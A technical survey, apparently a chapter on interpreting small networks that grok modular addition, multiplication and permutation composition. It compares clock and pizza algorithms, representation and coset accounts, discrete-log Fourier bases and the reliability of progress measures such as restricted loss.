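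Runs that never generalise have no key frequencies, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with successful runs. When Ding and colleagues turned off weight decay, all 29 frequencies remained and the network failed on unseen pairs. You could still take the top five frequencies, but the choice would be close to arbitrary. If you leave out the failed runs because the measure is undefined for them, you can't check whether the same early pattern also appears when no grokking follows.

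### Choosing frequencies without the final network

The largest of the 56 single-frequency excluded losses can be computed at each checkpoint without knowing which frequencies the final model uses, so this measure also works for runs that never generalise.

Its main weakness is that it can respond late to a solution spread redundantly over several frequencies. In the network of Ding and colleagues, three frequencies were enough to bring the loss close to zero, so removing one out of five may change very little. In the middle row of the modulo-5 table, removing either frequency leaves a loss of 0.32, while removing both gives the chance level of 1.61. It also helps to record which frequency gave the maximum, because the curve alone may not show a handover during training, for example from frequency 20 to 42.

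You can make a new list of frequencies at each checkpoint by ranking them by their size in the current neuron-logit map and keeping the top five. But this always gives you five, even in an untrained network. In a random network of the transformer's shape, the top five would hold roughly 10% of the map's squared size, compared with more than 99.99% at the end of the main run. Reporting this share with the restricted loss lets a reader tell whether the list means anything.

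Choosing the five frequencies that give the lowest restricted loss would be a mistake, because some of the 3.8 million possible sets will do well by luck. Testing the chosen set on unseen pairs would not reveal this, because restricted loss is almost the same on training and unseen pairs. Ranking frequencies by size is safer because it doesn't use the correct answers.

**All frequencies at once.** Ding and colleagues plot the strength of every frequency in the embedding over training, so both the ones that remain and the ones that fade are visible. This is the most direct protection against selecting by outcome. Since strength in the embedding doesn't show that a frequency affects the answers, it is better to make the same plot for the logits:

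αₖ = (2/113³) Σ L_c(a,b) cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), with the sum over all a, b and c.

This is the strength of the cosine that Fourier multiplication uses at frequency k. The cosines are orthogonal, so the value for one frequency is the same whether or not you include the others. A negative value means that the cosine lowers the right answer's logit. One pass over the 12,769 pairs gives all 56 values, so plotting them all takes hardly more compute than plotting five.

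The ideal lookup table from earlier, which gives the right answer a score of 18.5 on 30% of the pairs, provides a baseline. It adds about 0.1 to αₖ at every frequency, so memorisation would appear as a low, flat band, and a frequency used in the general solution should rise above it. The plot still assumes that the network scores candidates with this cosine, which a different algorithm might not do.

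Some summaries reduce the whole spectrum to one number. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks the inverse participation ratio of each neuron's Fourier coefficients. This ratio is the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1/m if m coefficients are equal and the rest are zero.

This calculation treats sines and cosines separately, so a neuron's score depends on the phase of its wave. A single-frequency neuron scores 1 if its wave is a plain cosine, but 0.5 if the wave is halfway between a cosine and a sine. If the phases are evenly spread, single-frequency neurons score 0.75 on average. Adding the squares of each cosine–sine pair before computing the ratio removes the problem.

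If you use the final model's list of key frequencies, you need to compare it with other lists at the same checkpoint. The simplest controls are random sets of five frequencies. About 61% of these contain none of the main run's key frequencies, 33% contain one and 6% contain two or more, so you should discard or mark the overlapping sets. You can also use the final lists from other seeds, which have the advantage of coming from real networks, but there are only a few.

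A closer match is possible because multiplying every number by a nonzero constant modulo 113 leaves the task unchanged. If you multiply the key frequencies by 2 modulo 113, and replace any result k above 56 with 113 − k, you get 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43. Cosines at these frequencies separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as cosines at the original five, but they put the candidates in a different order. Including other multipliers gives 55 matched sets in total, at least 35 of which contain no key frequency.

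Matched control sets can reveal a small bias in restricted loss. The lookup table with a score of 18.5 has a restricted loss of about 4.25 at the key frequencies, half a unit below chance, even though it has no general solution. Its signal is spread evenly over all frequencies, so the control sets would show the same drop. Only a difference between the key set and its controls would suggest that those five frequencies had already become special. If several control sets also fell far below 4.25, the network would have had other useful frequencies at that point in training. Nanda and colleagues do not report such a comparison for earlier checkpoints.

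You can also find when hindsight stops making a difference by listing the five strongest frequencies at each checkpoint and counting how many are in the final list. Once the two lists agree and stay the same, a researcher who didn't know the outcome would have chosen the same frequencies, provided the gap between the fifth and sixth was already clear.

In the networks of Ding and colleagues, the list of frequencies is probably fixed early. The gradient on the embedding peaked around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000 of 30,000, after which the embedding mainly shrank. The transformer's list may settle much later or earlier, since the transformer has attention, a smaller share of the pairs to train on and a learning rate ten times lower. Using the final frequencies would be safe throughout circuit formation if the list were fixed by epoch 1,400. If it were still changing at epoch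 5,000, the early part of the restricted-loss curve would reflect only the frequencies that lasted.

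## When the basis is right but the algorithm has been misread

Researchers can choose the right basis and frequencies and still misread how a network combines them into an answer. This has happened twice, once with modular addition and once with the composition of permutations.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms that use the same waves. They call Fourier multiplication the clock, because it adds angles the way we add hours on a clock, and the other algorithm the pizza.

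Both algorithms place each number a on a circle at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/P. The clock multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the angle w(a+b). The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network has to find which line a midpoint lies on, like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so setting t = w(a+b)/2 gives approximately cos(w(a+b)). ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

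At one frequency, the logits of candidate c are

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 1 when a = b and almost 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoints for different sums lie close together. The pizza algorithm therefore gives weak scores to some pairs at any one frequency and needs other frequencies to make up for them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

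They propose two diagnostics. The first, **gradient symmetricity**, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings, so the two gradients are the same and the score is 1. In an ideal clock, the gradients form an angle of w(a−b), so the score averages 0 over all pairs.

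**Distance irrelevance** is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over the differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A pizza scores close to 0, because a − b determines most of the variation. Zhong and colleagues treat values above about 0.4 as typical of clocks. However, a perfect clock would give every right answer the same logit, making the ratio 0/0, so a real clock's score depends on its imperfections.

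Zhong and colleagues' example pizza network scored 99.4% on the first measure and 0.17 on the second, while their example clock scored 33.4% and 0.85. The clock had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the inputs, and the pizza had constant attention, which adds up the inputs. The researchers then trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. Mostly constant attention led to pizzas and mostly ordinary attention to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary lay at a higher share of ordinary attention. At a width of 1,024, they got a pizza with fully ordinary attention after several tries.

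In their main run, Nanda and colleagues trained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 128. Such a network usually learns the clock algorithm. But many networks fit neither the clock nor the pizza description. Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the other networks' algorithms for later study.

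### What restricted loss keeps of a pizza

Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. Zhong and colleagues don't examine what this does to a pizza, so the following derivation is not theirs. It needs only the Fourier series of the absolute cosine:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/π) [ cos(w(a−b))/3 − cos(2w(a−b))/15 + cos(3w(a−b))/35 − … ]

The constant 2/π is the average of the factor over all differences. It is exact for a continuous circle, and for P = 113 the average is 0.63664 instead of 0.63662. Multiplying the series by cos(w(a+b−c)) gives the pizza's logits:

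(2/π) cos(w(a+b−c)) + (2/(3π)) [ cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c)) ] + smaller terms

The first term is a clock with 2/π, or about 64%, of the pizza's strength. The second favours the candidates 2a and 2b, each a third as strongly as the first favours the right answer. These candidates are right only when a = b.

When P is odd, each combination of a sum and a difference belongs to exactly one pair. If you average the logits over all pairs with the same sum, every wave in a − b cancels and only the first term remains. Restricted loss therefore turns a pizza into a weaker clock. The versions that keep 20 or 40 terms do the same in the main run, because they remove the other terms, which contain frequencies such as 2k and 3k. The 40-term version would keep some of them if both k and 2k were key frequencies, but none of the main run's five key frequencies is double another.

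This removes the pizza's weak pairs. Suppose the main run's network had five equally strong pizzas, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For two numbers that differ by 4, the factors would be 0.01, 0.73, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.88 respectively, an average of 0.36. For two equal numbers, every factor would be 1. Restricted loss would use 0.64 for both pairs.

The modulo-5 example shows the effect on the losses. Take a pizza of strength 10 at one frequency, with no memorisation. Its factor is 1 when a = b, 0.809 when the numbers differ by 1 in either direction around the circle, and 0.309 when they differ by 2. The average is 0.647, so compare it with a clock of strength 6.47:

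| | Loss when a = b | Loss at difference 1 | Loss at difference 2 | Average loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, strength 6.47 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1.61 |
| Pizza, strength 10 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.091 | 0.023 | 2.99 |

The two algorithms have the same restricted logits, so their restricted losses are also the same. This measure therefore can't distinguish them, even with a different threshold or a finer plot.

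In the table, the pizza's average loss is four times its restricted loss without any memorisation. The gap between test loss and restricted loss in a grokking run may therefore not be due only to memorised components that spoil the answers to unseen pairs. Part of the gap comes from averaging the logits over pairs that share a right answer. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so this averaging can never raise the average loss over those pairs.

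Excluded loss does differ between a clock and a pizza. It is exactly at chance for a perfect clock. Removing the waves in a + b from a pizza leaves a remainder that favours wrong answers on the weak pairs. Removing the key frequencies also raised the loss well above chance in the four other finished networks of Nanda and colleagues. A pizza's remainder would have this effect, but so would any other large remainder that favours wrong answers, so the high values don't identify the algorithm.

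How well the clock formula fits is another clue to which algorithm a network uses. In a pure pizza, cosines in a + b − c explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in the logits, however many frequencies the network uses. They explained 95% in the main run, so that network wasn't a pure pizza. In the two-frequency network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 63.9%, which is less than in a pure pizza.

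But a good fit can't rule out pizzas, because they can come in pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three circles in their pizza network had an "accompanying pizza" at twice the frequency, which does best on the pairs where the first does worst. At full strength, it adds

−½ [ cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c)) ]

to the logits. This has the same form as the pizza's largest error term, with the opposite sign. An accompanying pizza with 42% of the first one's strength would cancel that term exactly. The combined factor would then stay between 0.42 and 0.72 for all pairs, and the clock formula would explain 99% of the variance.

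In the finished network of Zhong and colleagues, removing the accompanying pizzas lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Earlier in the training of such a network, at epoch 600, removing just one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Restricted loss would miss this early contribution because an accompanying pizza contains no waves in a + b.

The algorithm may also change during training. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, and it gradually disappeared. They saw this in a single run trained on 80% of the pairs, so it isn't evidence that the main run changed in the same way. If a pizza of strength 10 turned into a clock of strength 6.47 in the modulo-5 example, the average loss would fall from 0.091 to 0.023 while restricted loss stayed flat.

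You can make the difference visible by computing the strength of each cosine separately for every difference d between a and b:

αₖ(d) = (2/P²) Σ L_c(a,b) cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), with the sum over all c and all pairs with a − b = d.

For a clock this quantity is the same at every d, while for a pizza it follows |cos(wₖd/2)|. Its average over d is the strength αₖ from the previous section, so you can calculate it using only the logits you already have. Plotting it at each checkpoint would show whether the dependence on a − b grows, fades or is absent throughout.

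### One algorithm or two?

Later work questions whether trained networks use a clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a clock and a pizza. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and examined their inputs before the ReLU. A clock should place these inputs on a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as the midpoints of a pizza do. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation.

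Their explanation starts from a simple model, in which a neuron's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the phases φ and φ′ are equal, this becomes

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

and the factor in a − b appears automatically. Across hundreds of networks, they found that the two phases were usually close in architectures that add the embeddings or pass them through attention, whether constant or ordinary. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

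This doesn't make the measurements of Zhong and colleagues wrong. The two groups looked at different parts of the network, and similar inputs to the neurons can still lead to logits that depend on a − b to different degrees. The accompanying pizza is one way this could happen. The conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is also hard to apply to the main run, where two attention heads already multiplied waves together before the hidden neurons. They trained their networks on 90% of the pairs in batches of 59, far from the conditions that produce a long delay.

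McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description that covers both algorithms and builds on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both cosets. Modulo 6, the numbers with the same remainder on division by 3 form the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

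A prime such as 113 has no useful divisors, but a wave can still group numbers approximately. A wave of frequency 14, for example, groups numbers that are 8 apart. A neuron at this frequency responds to a number c and, more weakly as the distance from c grows, to c ± 8, c ± 16 and so on. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Neurons at other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the candidate that scores well in all the groupings.

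They also show that few frequencies are needed, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of P. For P = 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies of strength 1 have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other candidate.

Restricted loss fits this broader description well, because its formula doesn't assume the clock algorithm. We would need that assumption to interpret a fall in restricted loss as the formation of Fourier multiplication. The broader description supports a weaker interpretation, that the key frequencies increasingly agree on the right answer. But it fits the clock and pizza algorithms equally well, so it can't describe a change from one to the other.

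### Representations or cosets?

The second dispute concerns networks that learn to compose permutations. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects, and composing two means carrying out one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition, and xy below means applying y first, then x. The permutations of n objects form a group called Sₙ. S₃ has six permutations and S₅ has 120.

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. For S₃, if you label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. A simpler representation assigns +1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections. In modular addition, the rotations by wa at a single frequency also form a representation, so representations extend the idea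 of a frequency to other groups.

A coset in S₃ can group permutations by where they send one object. Two permutations leave object 3 in place, two move it to place 1 and two move it to place 2. The first two form a subgroup, because composing them never moves object 3, and all three pairs are cosets of that subgroup.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) interpreted such networks in terms of group representations and built progress measures to match. According to the summary of their account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the network turns x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them and scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when z = xy. For a rotation it is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so this account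 generalises the clock.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. According to the paper, a neuron checks whether xy belongs to a certain coset. Suppose it checks whether xy moves object 3 to place 1. The input y contributes minus the number of the place to which it moves object 3, and x contributes the number of the place from which it moves an object to place 1. These numbers cancel exactly when xy moves object 3 to place 1. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active and lowers the scores of all candidates that move object 3 to place 1. Enough of these checks rule out every candidate except the right answer.

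A network of this kind still looks as if it uses representations. For example, the function on S₅ that is 1 when a permutation moves object 3 to place 1, and 0 otherwise, exactly equals a constant plus a combination of the entries of one four-dimensional representation. Finding the weights concentrated on that representation therefore doesn't show whether the network multiplies matrices or checks cosets.

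### Reconciling the two accounts

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at how the neurons work together. The four-dimensional representation of S₅ acts on five equally spaced vectors, one for each object, and a permutation of the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. In their account, each ordered pair of vectors b and b′ has its own neuron or group of neurons, and the logit of z is

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU( aᵀ(b − b′) ), with the sum over all 25 pairs.

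Here a is a fixed, learned vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing. The pairs with b = b′ then contribute nothing because their ReLU is zero. With vectors of length 1, any two different ones have an inner product of −1/4, so every other pair contributes zero or a positive amount. A wrong candidate moves some b′ onto a different b, where the inner product is 1, so the minus sign makes any contribution from that pair negative.

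This account combines parts of both earlier ones. The weights belong to a representation, and each neuron's input weights are constant on cosets. It also explains why the networks tend to learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ rather than another. The first needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

The formula of Wu and colleagues has a consequence for progress measures that they don't discuss. Suppose we average the logits over all pairs with the same product p = xy. As x varies, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ runs through the conjugates x⁻¹(zp⁻¹)x, and by Schur's lemma the average of its matrix is the identity times a quarter of the trace of ρ(zp⁻¹). The averaged logit is then a positive multiple of this trace, which for permutations equals the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the formula that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. A restricted loss that keeps only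 the part of the logits that depends on xy would therefore make the network look as if it followed their account exactly, just as averaging makes a pizza network look like a clock network.

### Testing explanations by proof

Removing or changing parts of a network doesn't reliably settle such disputes. Stander and colleagues had used interventions of this kind to support the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the account couldn't hold, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is right, though failing it can still count against the explanation.

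They therefore tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy. The approach comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which found that the tightness of the proved bound can grade how faithful an explanation is. You build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and work out how far the right answer's logit leads the others for each input pair. Then you calculate the largest possible difference between the idealised network's logits and the real network's. The real network is certain to be correct on any pair where the lead is larger than this difference. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to test every pair.

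Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Testing every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and gave 100% accuracy. Computing a bound from their own account of the algorithm took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. They found that many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from their formula. The bound averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks where they found no such departure.

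The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may be too pessimistic. They also found that all the networks, including those their own account failed to explain, had the features described in both earlier accounts.

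### What the early curves can still show

Misreading the algorithm doesn't change the measurements at earlier checkpoints. A fall in restricted loss still means the chosen frequencies or representations favour the right answers, and a rise in excluded loss still means the rest of the logits fits the training pairs less well. Nanda and colleagues' evidence for hidden change before the jump therefore doesn't depend on whether their network used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

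The explanation of what was forming is less secure. If the network used the pizza algorithm early on, the fall in restricted loss during circuit formation might reflect the growth of an algorithm that was later replaced. Some of the improvement during cleanup could also come from better scores on weak pairs rather than from the removal of memorised components. Measuring the strengths αₖ(d) at the saved checkpoints could help separate these possibilities.

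For permutations, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, avoid much of the dispute by asking only which representations the embeddings use. For S₅, they calculate a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional embedding space before training. It contains all the entries of one four-dimensional representation that distinguishes every permutation. They measure the share of the embedding's squared norm in this subspace. The share is about 13% for a random embedding, and they report that it rises long before test accuracy does.

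They also ran the kind of intervention that is missing for the main run. Their untouched networks took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Keeping the embeddings inside the 16-dimensional space throughout training cut the median to 150 steps, and projecting them into it only once, at the start, cut it to between 240 and 270. These results are strong evidence that finding the right representation accounts for most of the delay in these networks, whichever algorithm then uses it. Two four-dimensional representations of S₅ qualify under the calculation before training, so a measure fixed in advance has to track both.

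## When the operation changes and the Fourier basis no longer fits

In the disputes over the clock and pizza algorithms and over permutations, researchers mostly agreed on the basis and argued about how networks use it. For multiplication, the basis itself can be wrong. A network can multiply modulo a prime with the same algorithm it would use to add, but the waves that reveal the algorithm in addition don't reveal it here, because the network's waves follow a different ordering of the numbers.

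### Turning multiplication into addition

Take p = 7 and leave out 0. The powers of 3 run through all six remaining numbers before they repeat:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm, and 3 is a generator. To multiply 2 by 4, you add their logarithms, 2 and 4, to get 6, which is 0 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, which is correct because 2 × 4 = 8 = 1 modulo 7. The logarithms wrap around at p − 1 instead of p because there are p − 1 nonzero numbers modulo p.

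Every prime has a generator, so the same trick always works. Fourier multiplication then needs only a relabelling, and the score of candidate c at frequency k becomes

cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/(p − 1)),

which is largest when c = ab. A different generator would rename the frequencies without changing how many the network uses. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports two-layer networks that learned multiplication, but Gromov could not find a formula for suitable weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives one that uses discrete logarithms and a separate neuron for zero. Doshi, He and colleagues also trained a network modulo 97 and ordered its weights by discrete logarithm before taking the Fourier transform. The weights became steadily more concentrated on single frequencies as the network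 grokked.

### A perfect feature with a flat spectrum

To see what an addition reader would make of such a network, take one complex wave in the logarithm,

χ(a) = exp(2πij log(a)/(p − 1)), with χ(0) = 0,

where j is between 1 and p − 2. Its ordinary Fourier coefficient at frequency k is

G(k) = Σ χ(a) exp(−2πika/p), with the sum over all a.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, χ(ka) = χ(k)χ(a). If k isn't zero, x = ka runs through all the nonzero numbers as a does. Replacing a by x gives

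G(k) = G(1)/χ(k).

Since χ(k) has size 1, G(k) has the same size at every nonzero frequency. The squared sizes of all p coefficients sum to p(p − 1), and G(0) is zero, so each of the other p − 1 coefficients has size √p (the Gauss-sum identity).

You can check this at p = 7 with j = 3. The wave is +1 at 1, 2 and 4, and −1 at 3, 5 and 6. In logarithm order it alternates between +1 and −1, but in the usual order its Fourier coefficients at all six nonzero frequencies have size √7, about 2.65.

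At p = 113, the wave's Fourier coefficients have size 10.6 at every nonzero ordinary frequency. If the inputs are reordered by logarithm, the coefficient has size 112 at one frequency and zero at all the others. A single real cosine in the logarithm can look uneven in the ordinary basis, but the cosine and sine at one logarithm frequency together have exactly 1/56 of their squared size at each of the 56 ordinary frequencies. A perfect multiplication feature is therefore spread as evenly as possible over the ordinary frequencies.

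Restricted and excluded loss would also fail, because waves in a + b at five ordinary frequencies account for less than 0.1% of the squared size of a complex wave in log a + log b. In a network that multiplies perfectly, restricted loss would stay near chance and excluded loss would stay as low as the training loss. Both would be much the same in a network that had only memorised.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows how large the effect is in practice. Nguyen used the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues, but trained the network to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. It memorised by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The finished network looks very different in the two orders:

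| | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

For the usual order, Nguyen used waves with period 112 instead of 113, so the Gauss-sum identity doesn't apply exactly, but the spectrum was still nearly flat. Nguyen found similar sparse spectra for ten primes. With different seeds at p = 113, about 80% of networks showed the mechanism, and Nguyen doesn't describe the rest.

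The progress measures need the same change. In the formulas for restricted and excluded loss, you replace a and b with their logarithms, replace 113 with 112, and average over nonzero inputs only. At frequency 56, the sine is zero everywhere and the cosine is always +1 or −1, so the factor of 2 in front of the cosine coefficient has to become 1.

All this requires knowing the operation, or at least its table. The method Wang and colleagues used for addition and XOR would also find the logarithm waves from the table alone, but someone who sees only the weights has no table to start from.

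### Fourier measures for other operations

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues kept the ordinary Fourier basis and looked for patterns in it. They trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97, usually with 30% of the pairs and three seeds. They argued that exact analysis was difficult because not every operation has a known exact algorithm. They did not try to derive one for multiplication, and reported that the network uses all frequencies about equally. Nguyen attributes this result to the choice of basis, and the Gauss-sum identity supports that explanation.

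They propose two progress measures. Let μₖ and νₖ be the sizes of a weight matrix's cosine and sine coefficients at frequency k, for k from 1 to 48. **Fourier Frequency Density** (FFD) is the share of coefficients that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind:

FFD = (1/96) × [ number of k with μₖ > ½ max μ + number of k with νₖ > ½ max ν ]

Five equally strong frequencies and 43 empty ones give about 0.10, and a flat spectrum gives 1. **Fourier Coefficient Ratio** (FCR) compares cosines with sines:

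FCR = (1/48) Σ min(μₖ/νₖ, νₖ/μₖ)

It is 1 if they are equally strong at every frequency and close to 0 if one kind dominates. The printed definition of the coefficients sums over only half the inputs, but the example code uses all of them.

In the embedding, FFD falls during grokking for addition and subtraction while FCR stays high. For multiplication, FFD stays at 1 and FCR falls, and for ab + b both fall. For aⁿ + bⁿ, the embedding broadly resembles that of multiplication, but the neuron-logit map is sparse. For (a + b)ⁿ, the embedding is sparse but the neuron-logit map is not.

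Gromov's formulas explain much of this pattern. In his exact solution for f(a) + g(b), the input weights are waves in f(a) and g(b), while the output weights are ordinary waves in c. Relabelling the answer instead changes only the output weights. This gives each operation its own natural order:

| Operation | Waves in the embedding | Waves in the neuron-logit map |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | in a | in c |
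| ab | in log a | in log c |
| aⁿ + bⁿ | in aⁿ | in c |
| (a + b)ⁿ | in a | in the n-th roots of c |

An ordinary Fourier transform looks sparse where the waves are functions of a or c themselves, and usually looks dense elsewhere. A dense embedding therefore does not necessarily mean a more complicated algorithm.

The fall in FCR also has a likely explanation in the symmetry between a and −a. If n is even, aⁿ is the same for a and −a, so any function of aⁿ contains only cosines in the ordinary basis. For multiplication, log(−a) is log a plus half a cycle of logarithms, so waves at even logarithm frequencies contain only cosines and waves at odd logarithm frequencies contain only sines. A network that uses mostly even frequencies would therefore show a cosine bias, though it would still need at least one odd frequency to distinguish ab from −ab. In Nguyen's network, 47 is the only odd key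 frequency. FCR may therefore depend partly on which frequencies the network learns from a given seed, and a multiplication network with an equal mix of even and odd frequencies could generalise with little fall in FCR.

The timing of FFD also needs caution. Furuta and colleagues report that FFD bends at almost the same time as test accuracy levels off. With a threshold below one half, FFD fell only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a higher one it fell too early. They chose one half after seeing this, so the close match with test accuracy is partly a result of that choice.

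The restricted loss for subtraction is puzzling. Keeping only the key frequencies halved the addition network's loss, from about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, but raised the subtraction network's loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71. Even with all frequencies kept, the subtraction network's loss was 0.56. Furuta and colleagues conclude that this network has useful information at all frequencies and even in what the frequencies leave out.

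The choice of terms could also be responsible. Keeping the constant and every wave in a − b can't raise the average loss, by the averaging argument used for the pizza. So if the network also had a tiny loss on unseen pairs, the terms kept can't have been the full set of waves in a − b.

### Which operations grok, and what transfers

To compare what networks had learned, Furuta and colleagues took either the embedding or the rest of the transformer, except the output matrix, from a network that had grokked one task. They froze that part and trained the remaining weights on another task.

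Frozen embeddings from addition sped up subtraction, and vice versa. But addition embeddings prevented multiplication from grokking, even with 90% of the pairs as training data, and multiplication embeddings prevented addition from grokking. When the transformer was frozen instead, addition and multiplication sped each other up. We would expect this from the logarithm account, because the inner layers can combine waves in the same way for both tasks while the trainable input and output matrices learn the new order.

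Multiplication did grok with a frozen *random* embedding. A random embedding with 128 values per number contains every ordinary frequency, so later layers can build waves in the logarithm from it. An addition embedding contains only a few frequencies because weight decay has removed the rest. Any measure computed on a frozen embedding stays constant while the network groks, so the embedding can be the wrong place to look for signs of grokking.

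Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. When the transformer weights from a model trained on subtraction were frozen and a new embedding and output matrix were trained with them, the model could not learn even subtraction. So its failure on other tasks doesn't show that those tasks need a different algorithm.

Transfer helped with some simple expressions. On 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b, networks trained from scratch on 30% of the pairs reached only 2.5% to 3.7% test accuracy, but networks with a frozen addition embedding grokked. Networks with a frozen multiplication transformer likewise grokked ab ± b. Transfer helped little with higher-degree polynomials. Networks learned (a + b)³ from scratch with 30% of the pairs, but those with a frozen embedding or transformer from multiplication failed to learn it at any training share tested.

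Some polynomials were difficult even without frozen parts:

| Operation modulo 97 | Test accuracy with 30% of pairs | Smallest share of pairs that led to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| ab + b | 6.1% | 50% |
| a² + ab + b² | 34% | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 4.9% | 90% |
| a³ + ab² + b | 4.0% | none up to 90% |

The result for a³ + ab also depended on the prime. Networks trained on 90% of the pairs failed to grok it modulo 59 and 113.

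Doshi and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that networks generalise if the task has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). Relabelling each input and the answer turns such a task into addition. Their two-layer networks, trained on half the pairs modulo 97, reached 100% test accuracy on (4a + b²)³. Adding ab to that expression reduced test accuracy to 2.27%.

The rule helps explain ab + b, which equals (a + 1)b. The natural order is log(a + 1) for the first number and log b for the second, but the transformer uses one embedding for both numbers, so that embedding would have to contain waves in both orders. This may be why ab + b needs more data than plain multiplication.

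By contrast, a² + ab + b² doesn't appear to fit the rule. Furuta and colleagues call it non-factorizable, although modulo 97 it equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b). A network could compute it by adding and then multiplying, but each step would have its own natural order. FFD stayed flat for this operation in a network that did not generalise. Networks trained on 80% of the pairs did generalise, so a flat FFD in those networks would need another explanation.

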